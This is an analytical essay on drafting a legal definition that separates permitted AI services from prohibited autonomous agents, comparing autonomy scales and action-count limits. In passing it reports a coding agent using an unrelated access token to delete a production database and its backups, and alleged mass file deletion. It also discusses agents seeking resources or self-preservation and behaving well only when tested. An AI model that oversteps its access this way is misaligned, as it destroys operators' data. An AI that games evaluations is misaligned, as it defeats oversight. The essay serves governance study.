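# Drawing an enforceable legal line between permitted AI services and prohibited autonomous agents

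## What would the law have to tell apart?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with limited human direction. An AI service delivers bounded results for a given task, using bounded resources and in bounded time. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would permit services and prohibit agents, or at least those that pursue goals on their own over long periods. Such a prohibition needs a definition that a court, regulator or treaty partner can apply to particular software. This definition is hard to write because autonomy comes in degrees and ordinary software built around a permitted model can turn the model into an agent.

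### Services and the agents among them

In the book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI of any level of ability could take the form of a growing stock of services, including the service of developing new ones. He drew on what companies were already building, such as translation, image recognition and search. He wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford as an alternative to the then-common picture of advanced AI as a single superintelligent agent that improves itself and acts on the world in pursuit of its own goals.

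A service, in his usage, is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. His standard example is translation, which takes in text and produces text. A very good translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still be limited to translating the text it was given.

The safety argument depends on the bounds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Drexler replied that this holds for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system with one sentence to translate gains nothing by acquiring resources, and a developer who counts the cost of computation will train it not to try. But a narrow subject is not enough. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that even the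 goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A chess program is harmless because its hardware and time are limited. The short definition on the forum LessWrong therefore includes bounded resources, time and results, and contrasts the service with an agentic system that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

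Drexler counts agents as part of the service economy, calling them "a class of service-providing products". A self-driving car, for example, is an agent that provides the service of driving. A statute that permitted "services" and prohibited "agents" would therefore both permit and prohibit the same car. The law has to distinguish, within services, between agents with limited tasks, resources and running time and agents with open-ended goals. Drexler offers a drafter little help in placing this line. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and says the same of agents and non-agents. He also warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

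Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, doubted that the bounds would last. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he pointed out that some service has to combine the others. That service would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably episodes of arbitrary length in which to carry out complex plans, so it would in practice be a long-running agent, even if it were called a service. Firms would also have reasons to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or another's execution of it, the firm may merge the two systems and give the result a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler, by Ngo's account, agreed that this was dangerous. Ngo also worried that a fuzzy notion of "service" had simply replaced the fuzzy concept of general AI.

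Four years after the report, with language models such as GPT-4 in wide use, its author reviewed it section by section. He thought the broad picture had held up well, since people were applying the models to focused tasks and persistent memory remained optional. But he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and now one general technology provided many different ones. He conceded that general agents looked more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. Depending on the prompt, a language model can play a system with bounded goals or one that plans world conquest. This matters a good deal for a legal definition. An inspector in 2019 could have examined a translation system and seen that it only translated, but examining a general language model on its own does not settle whether someone will run it as a service or as an open-ended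 agent.

### Why prohibit, and why not

The case for a prohibition starts from open-ended goals, because a system that works for months toward almost any goal has a use for money, more computing power and staying switched on, and a capable enough system might secure these before its operators noticed. Drexler, who proposed no ban, accepted that general, self-modifying agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks if people failed to direct or constrain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents also leave people fewer opportunities to intervene when something goes wrong, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, repeats this finding. If the harm could be irreversible, a penalty afterwards comes too late, so the law has to act before anyone runs the system. This reasoning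 underlies proposals such as the one Michael Cohen and co-authors made in 2024 to prohibit sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", systems that plan toward goals over long periods better than people do.

Others would regulate what people do with agents, or make whoever deploys an agent pay for the damage. The same coding agent can repair a hospital's billing software or break into it, and laws against intrusion already cover the break-in without defining an agent. This approach spares harmless uses and doesn't depend on a worldwide agreement not to build something, which Ngo thought too hard to rely on. But it requires finding a responsible person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reports the common view that generative AI is a tool whose harm depends on the user. It argues that agents fit this view poorly, because an agent acts for itself, can hire people to do parts of a job,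 and operates under a legal system built for human operators. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds the case of agents from different organisations that cooperate toward a shared goal by unlawful means such as price-fixing. A legislature could solve much of this problem through strict liability, which would make deployers liable without proof of fault. Strict liability does little about a harm too large for any deployer to pay for, so the choice between the two approaches depends heavily on how likely one thinks such a harm is.

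### The parts of a system and four ways it can vary

An agent has several parts. The model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs, and it does nothing between inputs. The scaffold is the software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and instructions. (Reid and colleagues call the part that runs this loop the "harness" and use "scaffold" only for the additional tools and memory.) Tools are what the model can use through the scaffold, such as a web browser, a command line or an e-mail account. Permissions determine which tools the model may use and on what. The deployed system is all of these parts plus any human supervision.

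In an agent loop, the model plans a step, the surrounding software (the scaffold) carries it out with a tool, and the outcome goes back to the model as its next input. Reid and colleagues treat this loop as the mark of an agent, and a single prompt with a single answer falls outside their definition. The scaffold also contains any checkpoints where a person must approve an action, so an operator can remove them without changing the model. But a loop around a weak model accomplishes little, and much of the skill of today's agents comes from training in multi-step planning and tool use.

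Deployed systems vary along four dimensions that a definition might use. Suppose, for example, that a system answers a company's e-mail. It drafts a reply to one message at a time, a clerk approves each draft, it retains nothing once a draft is done, and it can access only the mailbox.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. If the company lets the system send replies without the clerk reading them, its autonomy rises and the other three properties stay the same. Horizon is how far ahead a system plans or works toward one goal. The system would have a long horizon if it planned a contract negotiation ending in six months, even if it did so in one session, submitted only the opening message for the clerk's approval and then discarded the plan. (The research organisation METR uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task a model can complete at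 a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.) Persistence is whether a system keeps its goal, memory and activity from one session to the next. A system that keeps a file on every correspondent and resumes each morning where it left off has persistence, even if it never plans beyond the next reply. Scope is the range of tasks, tools and environments open to a system. It grows if the company adds access to the calendar and the bank account, even if the clerk still approves every step.

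Developers set these properties separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that could only read until its designers gave it a tool for sending e-mail. They then had to decide how much human review the new ability required. The paper also describes an escalation rule under which a system handles high-confidence items alone and routes the others to a domain expert, so its autonomy changes from one item to the next within a single deployment. Researchers can also isolate autonomy from the other properties. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on how people assign causal responsibility, varied autonomy between scenarios while keeping generality and goal complexity the same. Its working assumption was that autonomy is continuous and has several components, which would make it hard to grade on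 a numbered scale.

The words have rival meanings too. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses "generality" for an agent's ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. That is close to scope, but a model with high generality has very little scope if it is confined to one mailbox. The ambiguity in "autonomy" is worse. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts and learning. By that test, a thermostat that runs untended for ten years has almost no autonomy, while a system that learns constantly from experience could have a great deal even if a person approves its every action. If a statute left "autonomy" undefined, a judge would have to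 choose between this meaning and operating without human supervision.

### Two tests for a definition

A definition can be a rule, which fixes the test in advance, or a standard, which leaves a judgment for later. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. For agents, a rule might forbid more than 100 actions in a row without human approval, and a standard might forbid "an unreasonable degree of autonomy".

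A developer can check compliance with the rule before release, a regulator can check it against the logs, and two governments that distrust each other can at least agree on a number. But the rule also shows developers how to stay just under the limit. An operator could run 99 actions, have someone click a button, and run 99 more. The standard can cover that workaround and others nobody has thought of yet, but a developer learns what "unreasonable" meant only after a court has decided, which is a serious defect if the penalty is prison.

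*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act does not define an agent and describes AI systems by their function, including operation with "varying levels of autonomy", so that legislators need not revise the text whenever architectures change. That phrase works well for deciding which systems a statute covers, but a prohibition would also have to specify which level of autonomy is too high.

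The other test is how closely a definition fits the harm it targets. A definition is over-inclusive if it catches harmless things and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones, and it can easily be both. The agentic loop would be a badly over-inclusive legal test because, as Reid and colleagues observe, chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation have such loops. *Law at the Speed of AI* covers even more, including drones, vehicles, robots, agents that other agents create, and groups of agents acting together. That breadth is useful in a survey of legal problems, but a ban that broad would prohibit many harmless systems.

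A narrower definition risks the opposite error of missing systems the law should cover. A ban limited to language models would exempt the chess engine, but also a dangerous agent built on some other technology. Russell and Norvig's sense of autonomy, read strictly, might exclude most commercial systems, because these commonly stop learning once released. A precise test can also be a poor measure of risk. A threshold of 100 actions is easy to verify, but 100 database lookups are harmless and a single bank transfer may not be.

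### The scheduled assistant

In this invented example, these difficulties occur together in one ordinary piece of software. A firm uses a model that the law permits. A scheduler, a standard utility that starts programs at set times, starts the model every ten minutes. Each time, the model reads a notes file, runs up to 30 commands on the firm's computers, records what it did and what should come next, and stops. It proposes changes to the firm's code when they are ready, and a person must approve each one before it can enter the product.

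Each session on its own looks like a service, with a small task, a cap on commands and an end within minutes, but a day contains 144 sessions and up to 4,320 commands. The approver sees the proposed changes but need not see the commands that led to them, some of which could delete files or send data elsewhere if the permissions allow it. So the assistant has little autonomy over the product and a lot over the machines it works on. The model retains nothing between sessions, yet the notes file lets the deployed system pursue one goal for months. The system's horizon is ten minutes if measured by one session, and might be a year if measured by the notes. Its scope is whatever the firm's permissions allow. The firm could remove the approver or raise the cap from 30 commands to 3,000 by editing a configuration file, without changing the model.

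## Can autonomy be graded on a scale a regulator could use?

The motor industry has had a numbered scale of automation since 2014, and several of the scales that researchers propose for AI agents borrow from it. It comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes industry standards. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from Level 0, at which a person does all the driving, to Level 5, at which the system can do all of it under any conditions. SAE lists answering questions of scope in laws and regulations among the purposes of the levels. It also lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, which should concern anyone drafting a statute that relies on that word.

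### What a driving level depends on

At Level 1 the system handles one part of the driving, such as keeping speed. At Level 2 it combines several parts, but the driver has to watch the road and deal with whatever the system misses. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over while it stays within its conditions, which might be one neighbourhood in good weather. The level therefore depends on how much of the driving the system does, who responds when something goes wrong, and where the system may operate. Automatic emergency braking acts without a human decision but has no level, because it intervenes only for a moment.

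Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that levels apply to features rather than cars, because a feature may not always be engaged or available. The same car can be at Level 1 on one street and Level 3 on a motorway. In a presentation on the website of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, SAE International applied the levels to all the functions a driver can engage at the same time, whichever system provides them. A manufacturer therefore can't keep a car at Level 1 by splitting steering and speed control into two products.

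The human's role is harder to determine. SAE International defines each role by the system's design, not by what people do, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. This is sensible for a technical vocabulary, since a car's level would otherwise change whenever someone looked at a phone, but it means an inspector can't always determine the level by watching the car. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a US research group, developed a method for classifying features and noted in its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* that classifying them correctly would require the manufacturer's description of proper use. US policy in 2016 made manufacturers responsible for determining their vehicles' levels, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. NHTSA would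 review each level and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed.

A maker's description can therefore decide the level. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable from a Level 4 robotaxi, yet regulators would still count it as Level 2 because its maker says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. S&P Global Mobility reports that the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is so poorly specified that the industry now treats "L2+" as a goal in itself, and many firms avoid Level 3. A prohibition that started at a particular level would give AI developers a much stronger reason than carmakers have to stop just below it.

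### Grading an agent by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. In their example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and change only the user's role.

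| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and does the work | Control the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads the reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan and take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking the user about direction and sources | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, perhaps with no way to take over |
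| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, a missing key or a sign-off | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Writes the full report and finds its own way around obstacles | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

A judge could probably apply most of this table, unlike the phrase "a high degree of autonomy", but Levels 4 and 5 pose problems. A Level 5 agent gives users no means of involvement apart from an off-switch, so a product with a working comment box falls outside the definition. A Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need the user's approval, and Feng and colleagues leave open how it could do so reliably. They also worry that approvers may click without reading. Their "user" may be another AI agent, since they wanted the scale to cover systems of several agents. A statute that copied their definition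 would therefore let a developer meet the Level 4 requirement by having a program, rather than a person, give approval.

They propose using the levels in an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and its environment. They suggest that an outside body issue it, such as a government institute, a nonprofit like METR or a company. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until renewed, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. This improves on the American policy on cars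 because it takes the final decision away from the maker.

The certifier would need a test, and the proposed one, an "assisted evaluation", sets an agent's level by the least human involvement it needs to succeed at a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks with no help, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at Level 5. If not, the testers add the approvals typical of Level 4, then the advice typical of Level 3, and so on until it passes. But a poor agent may pass only with constant help and so receive a low level, even if its developer means to run it unsupervised. Harder tasks would also lower any agent's level. The result therefore depends partly on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy, and a developer allowed to choose the tasks could influence the level.

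### Reading autonomy from the code

Inspecting the scaffold avoids this problem, because the code shows what the developer allowed whether or not the agent is any good. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this on applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

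- Actions run from conversation only, through preset tools, to code execution that permits anything.
- The environment may be tightly limited, protected by a container (a sealed-off space on the computer) or unconstrained.
- Orchestration, the order in which agents act and respond, may be fixed, flexible with a limit or unlimited.
- Human involvement ranges from asking the user at every step to never asking.
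- Observability ranges from dashboards that explain the agent's activity, through logs, to no record.

Much of an agent's autonomy depends on a few settings. In AutoGen, for example, a single parameter determines whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only about when to stop, or never asks.

In a pilot, three researchers scored ten applications. Eight received the highest score for actions, seven for an unconstrained environment and seven for lack of human involvement. All ten had logs. Letta and Langflow received the highest score on every attribute except observability. GPT-Academic matched them on actions, environment and orchestration, but always consulted the user. The pilot didn't combine the attributes into a single grade, and it isn't obvious whether GPT-Academic belongs one level below Letta or at the other end of a scale.

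The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions. The low score for actions may be partly an artefact, since kappa tends to fall when most items belong in one category. But Cihon and colleagues also give a practical reason, which is that developers add custom tools and other frameworks that make it harder to see what an agent can do. Ten applications are too few to show how well inspectors would do with practice. Still, the low agreement on actions is worrying for a criminal prohibition, because what the agent could do is likely to be the main fact in dispute.

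A system can also have less human oversight than its settings suggest. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for human input may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. The user may chat with one agent while many others work out of sight. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer might depend on which actions need approval, which a count of approvals doesn't show.

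### Autonomy, ability and permission

An agent can be very autonomous and nearly harmless. Feng and colleagues describe one that runs continuously without supervision but can use only a calculator. This is the main reason to grade other properties as well, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Their autonomy scale adapts the levels of driving automation. At A.0, the system acts only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates. An A.1 system automates one task and an A.2 system several, with the principal ready to take control. At A.3, the system does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it does everything without any oversight.

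They add three more scales from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or one it affects only through people. Goal complexity rises from a single goal pursued directly to goals the agent generates for itself. Generality rises from one task to the full range of human cognitive work.

Their worked examples suggest that the autonomy grade alone is a poor basis for a ban. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 language model that could operate a browser, are both at A.3. A Waymo robotaxi is at A.4. A ban starting at A.3 would therefore prohibit a board-game program, and a ban starting at A.4 would prohibit the taxi but permit Claude, a general-purpose computer agent. The other scales separate AlphaGo from Claude. AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality,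 while Claude scores 3, 4 and 3. A legislature could combine the grades, for instance by prohibiting systems at A.3 or above that also score at least 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. This would exempt AlphaGo and the taxi, but it would prohibit Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which few people would now call dangerous.

The grades also rest on judgment. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) object that the generality scale depends on "mastery" of tasks without defining it. The efficacy scale also has a gap, because its three kinds of environment don't cover an agent that deletes files on a company's server. Such an agent is not in a simulation, doesn't need a human intermediary and handles no tangible objects.

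In July 2026 a group at ExxonMobil proposed a different separation. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each system one grade for what it can do and another for what its organisation allows it to do. Capability runs from C1, a tool such as a pattern-recognition model, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

- At A1 the agent performs a bounded task when someone calls it.
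- At A2 it gives advice, and people do everything else.
- At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions must have human approval, be reversible or come with some other mitigation.
- At A4 people set goals and constraints but don't approve individual steps.
- At A5 the organisation delegates authority to the agent within written policies.

Capability sets the ceiling, and the reviewers then choose the permission level at which the risk is acceptable.

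The company's systems illustrate the gap between capability and permission. One finds and repairs missing data from drilling sensors. Each agent inside it is only at C3, but the system has capability C4 because Zheng and colleagues insist on grading the combined system. Its permission is A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Another system advises engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has capability C3 and permission A2 because a sizing mistake can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

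This vocabulary would help a legislature specify what it is prohibiting. But Zheng and colleagues designed the permission scale for a company governing itself. They consider it an advantage that an organisation can move a system from A2 to A3 without reassessing its capability. If a regulator had accepted the system because it only gave advice, that flexibility would be a loophole unless the law required notice of the change. The evidence is also thin. It consists of two deployments that the company graded itself, and no one has yet tested whether different reviewers would assign the same levels.

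### One assistant on six scales

A regulator who wanted to adopt one of these scales would first have to choose among incompatible vocabularies, and a statute that referred to "level 3" would have to name the scale. Lassiter and Bent compare several. In one, from Morris and colleagues, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues give these roles to the user, in the reverse order. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has only four levels: the system merely recommends, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement.

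The scheduled assistant from the earlier example runs commands unattended but needs a person's approval to change the product's code, so its grade depends on which activity the grader looks at. The driving levels apply only by analogy, and a careful reader could place several of the other grades one level higher or lower.

| Scale | Changes to the product | Commands on the firm's machines |
|---|---|---|
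| SAE International, by analogy | Level 2: a person must check the work | Level 4: no one needs to take over within set conditions |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4: approver | Level 5: observer, if people can only read logs or switch it off |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.3 | A.4 |
| Cihon and colleagues, human involvement | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | A4, unless the firm can reverse or contain the effects |
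| OECD | Acts once a person approves | Acts unless stopped, or with no human involvement |

Every scale grades the commands as more autonomous than the code changes. A developer would naturally describe the product by its approval step, while an inspector concerned about deleted files would look at the commands. A workable rule would have to grade the product by its most autonomous activity. Otherwise, one token approval step could lower the grade of the whole product.

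The remaining grades depend on where the inspector looks. The assistant's capability is probably C4, since it can plan and complete open-ended work. An inspector who reads only the agent's code would give it a middle score for orchestration, because each session is capped at 30 commands. One who also checked the separate scheduler would see that the series of sessions has no planned end. The notes file lets the assistant pursue one goal for months, but it changes none of the autonomy grades in the table. Lassiter and Bent treat coherence over time as a separate dimension from autonomy, though they recommend that researchers develop benchmarks for agents' memory.

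They also list a measure that doesn't use levels, the number of human interventions divided by the number of steps. If the assistant ran all of its 4,320 permitted commands in a day and a person approved six code changes, there would be one intervention per 720 steps. This ratio is precise and fairly easy to audit. But the firm could raise it tenfold by splitting each code change into ten trivial ones, without supervising the commands any more closely.

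### Does the level belong to the product or to the customer's settings?

If the same software can run at several levels, a legislature has to decide which one counts. It could grade a product by the highest level that any setting allows. The developer could then check compliance before release, and customers couldn't make a lawful product unlawful by changing a setting. But this rule would be far too broad. It would put most general tools for building agents at the top of the scale, including AutoGen, which has a setting never to ask a human.

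Grading each deployment as the customer configures it fits the harm better. The driving levels work this way, since they depend on which features are engaged, and an autonomy certificate would too, since it covers one specification in one environment. The drawback is that responsibility spreads to thousands of customers, some of whom won't know that they have crossed a threshold. A firm that raised its assistant's cap from 30 commands to 3,000 would need a new certificate if the certifier had counted the cap as part of the specification. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour regular reappraisal of particular deployments for this reason, and they ask, but don't answer, at what point a modified agent becomes a different agent.

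A third possibility is to regulate a product's default settings. Cihon and colleagues found that the developers in their sample mostly kept AutoGen's defaults, although Composio consistently ran code outside the protective container. A rule requiring human approval by default might therefore change many ordinary deployments with little effort. It would not stop an operator who wanted an unsupervised agent, the person a prohibition most needs to stop.

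The choice of level matters as much as the choice of what to grade. If a ban started at Level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, a developer could escape it by adding a single approval. In an example they give, a Level 4 agent needs one click to earn money that a Level 5 agent would earn alone, and the two pose similar risks. A ban starting at Level 4 would cover the scheduled assistant, but the firm could then have it consult someone about its plans at intervals and argue that it had become a Level 3 agent. That might be a real gain, since a person would at least see the plan, but the assistant would still run the same commands between consultations.

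A stricter ban could require a person to approve every command. At full use the assistant runs one every 20 seconds, day and night. The firm would have to either slow it down, which may be what the legislature wants, or hire people to approve commands at that pace. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* warns that making a human supervisor responsible doesn't by itself produce safe outcomes, because people need time to perceive a problem and respond.

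A level of autonomy would work better as one condition among several. A law could prohibit agents at Level 4 or above only if they can also take serious and irreversible actions without a person's approval. This would permit the unsupervised calculator and prohibit the assistant if its permissions let it destroy the firm's records. But a court would have to decide what an agent was able to do and which of those actions were serious, and the pilot's raters agreed least about actions.

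## Can a prohibited agent be defined by what it does?

A level of autonomy describes how a developer set up a system. A legislature could instead look at what the system does when it runs, for instance by limiting how many actions it may take before a person intervenes. Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, gives the most developed proposal of this kind in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). He wants to prevent human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, and has in mind the long-term planning agents that Cohen and co-authors would prohibit. He offers the limit as a baseline for further research, to be used alongside measures such as thresholds for computing power.

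### Why count actions?

Researchers in safe machine learning usually judge whether an action is safe by the state of the environment. Swinging a robot arm, for example, is safe in an empty room but unsafe when someone is standing next to it. Osogami argues that this approach fails for agents operating in the open world, because they observe only a small part of it and nobody knows which features would warn of a catastrophe. Actions are easier to handle than states. Developers choose an agent's tools and commands, so they know the set of possible actions before release, and the agent observes each action it takes.

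He argues that developers can leave out any action that could cause a catastrophe on its own, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances. But a series of these actions can gradually change conditions until the next one does great damage. The law should therefore assess whole sequences of actions.

Suppose experience shows that every sequence of T−1 actions has very low risk and leaves the world in a normal condition. The next action then starts from a normal condition, where no single action can cause a catastrophe. A sequence of T actions therefore has low risk, so agents may take T actions in a row. If they do so for long enough without trouble, regulators can reclassify sequences of T actions as very low risk and allow sequences of T+1.

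A regulator can't observe the starting state, so the sequence has to be safe from any state that would normally occur without the agent. Osogami concedes that this requirement may look too conservative. He replies that some systems settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they start, but admits that real environments rarely do.

He then extends the argument from shorter sequences to similar ones. Each sequence x has an unknown risk score g(x) and is acceptable if g(x) ≤ 0. He assumes only that similar sequences have similar scores, so that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d(x, y), where d measures the distance between sequences. If a trusted sequence has a score of −ε or lower, any sequence within distance ε of it has a score of at most −ε + ε = 0, so it is also acceptable. A regulation then has three parts: the trusted sequences, the distance measure and the margin ε. In one of his examples, regulators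 trust all sequences of up to 1,000 actions, measure distance by the difference in length and set ε at 1, which would allow sequences of 1,001 actions.

Length is a crude measure of distance. Any two sequences of 50 actions have a distance of zero between them, so the assumption implies that 50 database lookups and 50 bank transfers have the same risk score. A finer measure would avoid this. Osogami mentions dynamic time warping, which can match sequences of similar actions performed at different speeds. But someone would have to decide how far a lookup is from a transfer, which is much of the original problem.

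### A limit of 50 actions

Suppose a regulator has good evidence about sequences of 49 actions and sets the limit at 50. An agent that hasn't finished after 50 actions must stop and consult a person, and may continue only under that person's careful supervision.

One waking of the scheduled assistant takes at most 32 actions, its 30 commands plus reading and writing the notes, which is 18 below Osogami's limit of 50. If the firm raised the cap to 3,000 commands, a single waking could break the limit, and an inspector could see this from the configuration file. The next waking is harder to classify because a timer starts it without human intervention. On a literal reading of Osogami's limit, the count continues and the assistant reaches 50 during its second waking. If the law instead counts each waking separately, the assistant can run for months without breaking the limit.

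### Short disasters and long routines

A short sequence of actions can do serious harm. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. According to founder Jeremy Crane's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, along with the backups on it. The deletion took one call and nine seconds, so a limit of 50 actions would not have prevented it.

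Osogami could answer that he is concerned with extinction, not lost bookings. He also holds that dangerous actions shouldn't be available to an agent, and that an agent is not fit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. That condition is very demanding. An agent with a command line can run almost any program, so the scheduled assistant would probably fail the condition before anyone counted its actions. The restriction on available actions would then matter much more than the limit on length.

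The PocketOS case also casts doubt on the premise that developers know which actions an agent can take. Crane had created the token to manage web domains. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, he did not know that it also gave authority to delete volumes.

Long sequences, on the other hand, can be trivial. An agent that checks 10,000 invoices against a ledger will exceed almost any limit. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk, but argues that longer sequences allow more outcomes, including more dangerous ones. With 20 possible actions, there are 400 sequences of two actions and 8,000 of three. This justifies more care with longer runs, but is a poor reason to prohibit the invoice checker. He would therefore let regulators set different limits for different types of agent and count only designated actions,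 such as those with tangible effects outside the system. The invoice checker would then stay within the limit if reading a ledger didn't count.

### What is one action?

The number of actions also depends on what counts as one action. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed a developer's files. That is 48,000 actions if each deleted file counts as one, but it could be far fewer if each command does, because a single command can empty a folder of any size. A developer could also put 100 steps into a script and have the agent run it as one action.

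Under Osogami's scheme, developers or deployers would submit a description of the permitted actions, a limit on the length of action sequences, an explanation of how they measure that length, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. He expects them to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work. This gives them an incentive to count large pieces of work as single actions, and only the regulator's review would counteract it. The regulator could fix the unit itself, for example by counting every change to a stored file as one action, but an ordinary software update might then exceed the limit. Osogami leaves open which actions should count. He would count the actions of agents that work together as one sequence, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

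### Could anyone show that 49 actions are safe?

The argument from T−1 to T is only as good as the evidence about T−1. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are more than 10^63 sequences of 49 actions, so testers can try only a tiny sample. Osogami would rely on performance records, validation tests and periods of use without unacceptable behaviour. But even a million runs without a catastrophe would show, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the chance of one is below about three in a million per run. If people started a million runs a day, that could still mean about three catastrophes a day.

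The calculation also assumes that later runs resemble the tested ones, which Osogami gives reasons to doubt. He warns that an advanced agent may recognise a test and behave harmlessly, or wait until a set date before doing anything dangerous. Such an agent could pass every trial of 49 actions. A good record is better evidence against ordinary faults, such as errors that accumulate over a long run, than against the deliberate deception that worries him most.

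He replies that his assumptions need empirical verification and that no theory can guarantee them. He adds that aviation and nuclear power also have failures despite strict rules. He intends the method to slow the growth of autonomy. If regulators began with one action and observed each new length for a month, they would reach 50 actions after about four years. They could start higher if they accepted the record of existing agents, but that record is no better at revealing an agent that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

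### A list of forbidden acts

A legislature could instead list what no AI system may do. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and eight co-authors discuss candidates such as self-replication, breaking into computer systems, physically attacking people and impersonating a human. They suggest that a good prohibition is clear enough to measure, concerns something obviously unacceptable, and applies in every country and context. Some of their candidates do not meet these criteria, since whether an answer counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows and intends, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

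A ban on breaking into computer systems is much easier to apply than a limit on autonomy, partly because the law already covers unauthorised access. But a list of prohibited acts doesn't separate agents from services. A chatbot that answers one question at a time can defame someone, and an agent can pursue a goal for a year without doing anything on the list. A legislature that mainly cares about damage may see this as an advantage. Dunlop, Pan and colleagues argue in *Position* that liability law can work from the properties of agents and the harm they foreseeably cause, without a threshold for what counts as an agent. But if a legislature fears long-running agents as such, a list of acts doesn't prohibit them. Some lists therefore add a type of system. Fast Company (2025) reports that supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, include systems that autonomously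 pursue goals nobody can reliably constrain, but that item again requires a definition of an agent.

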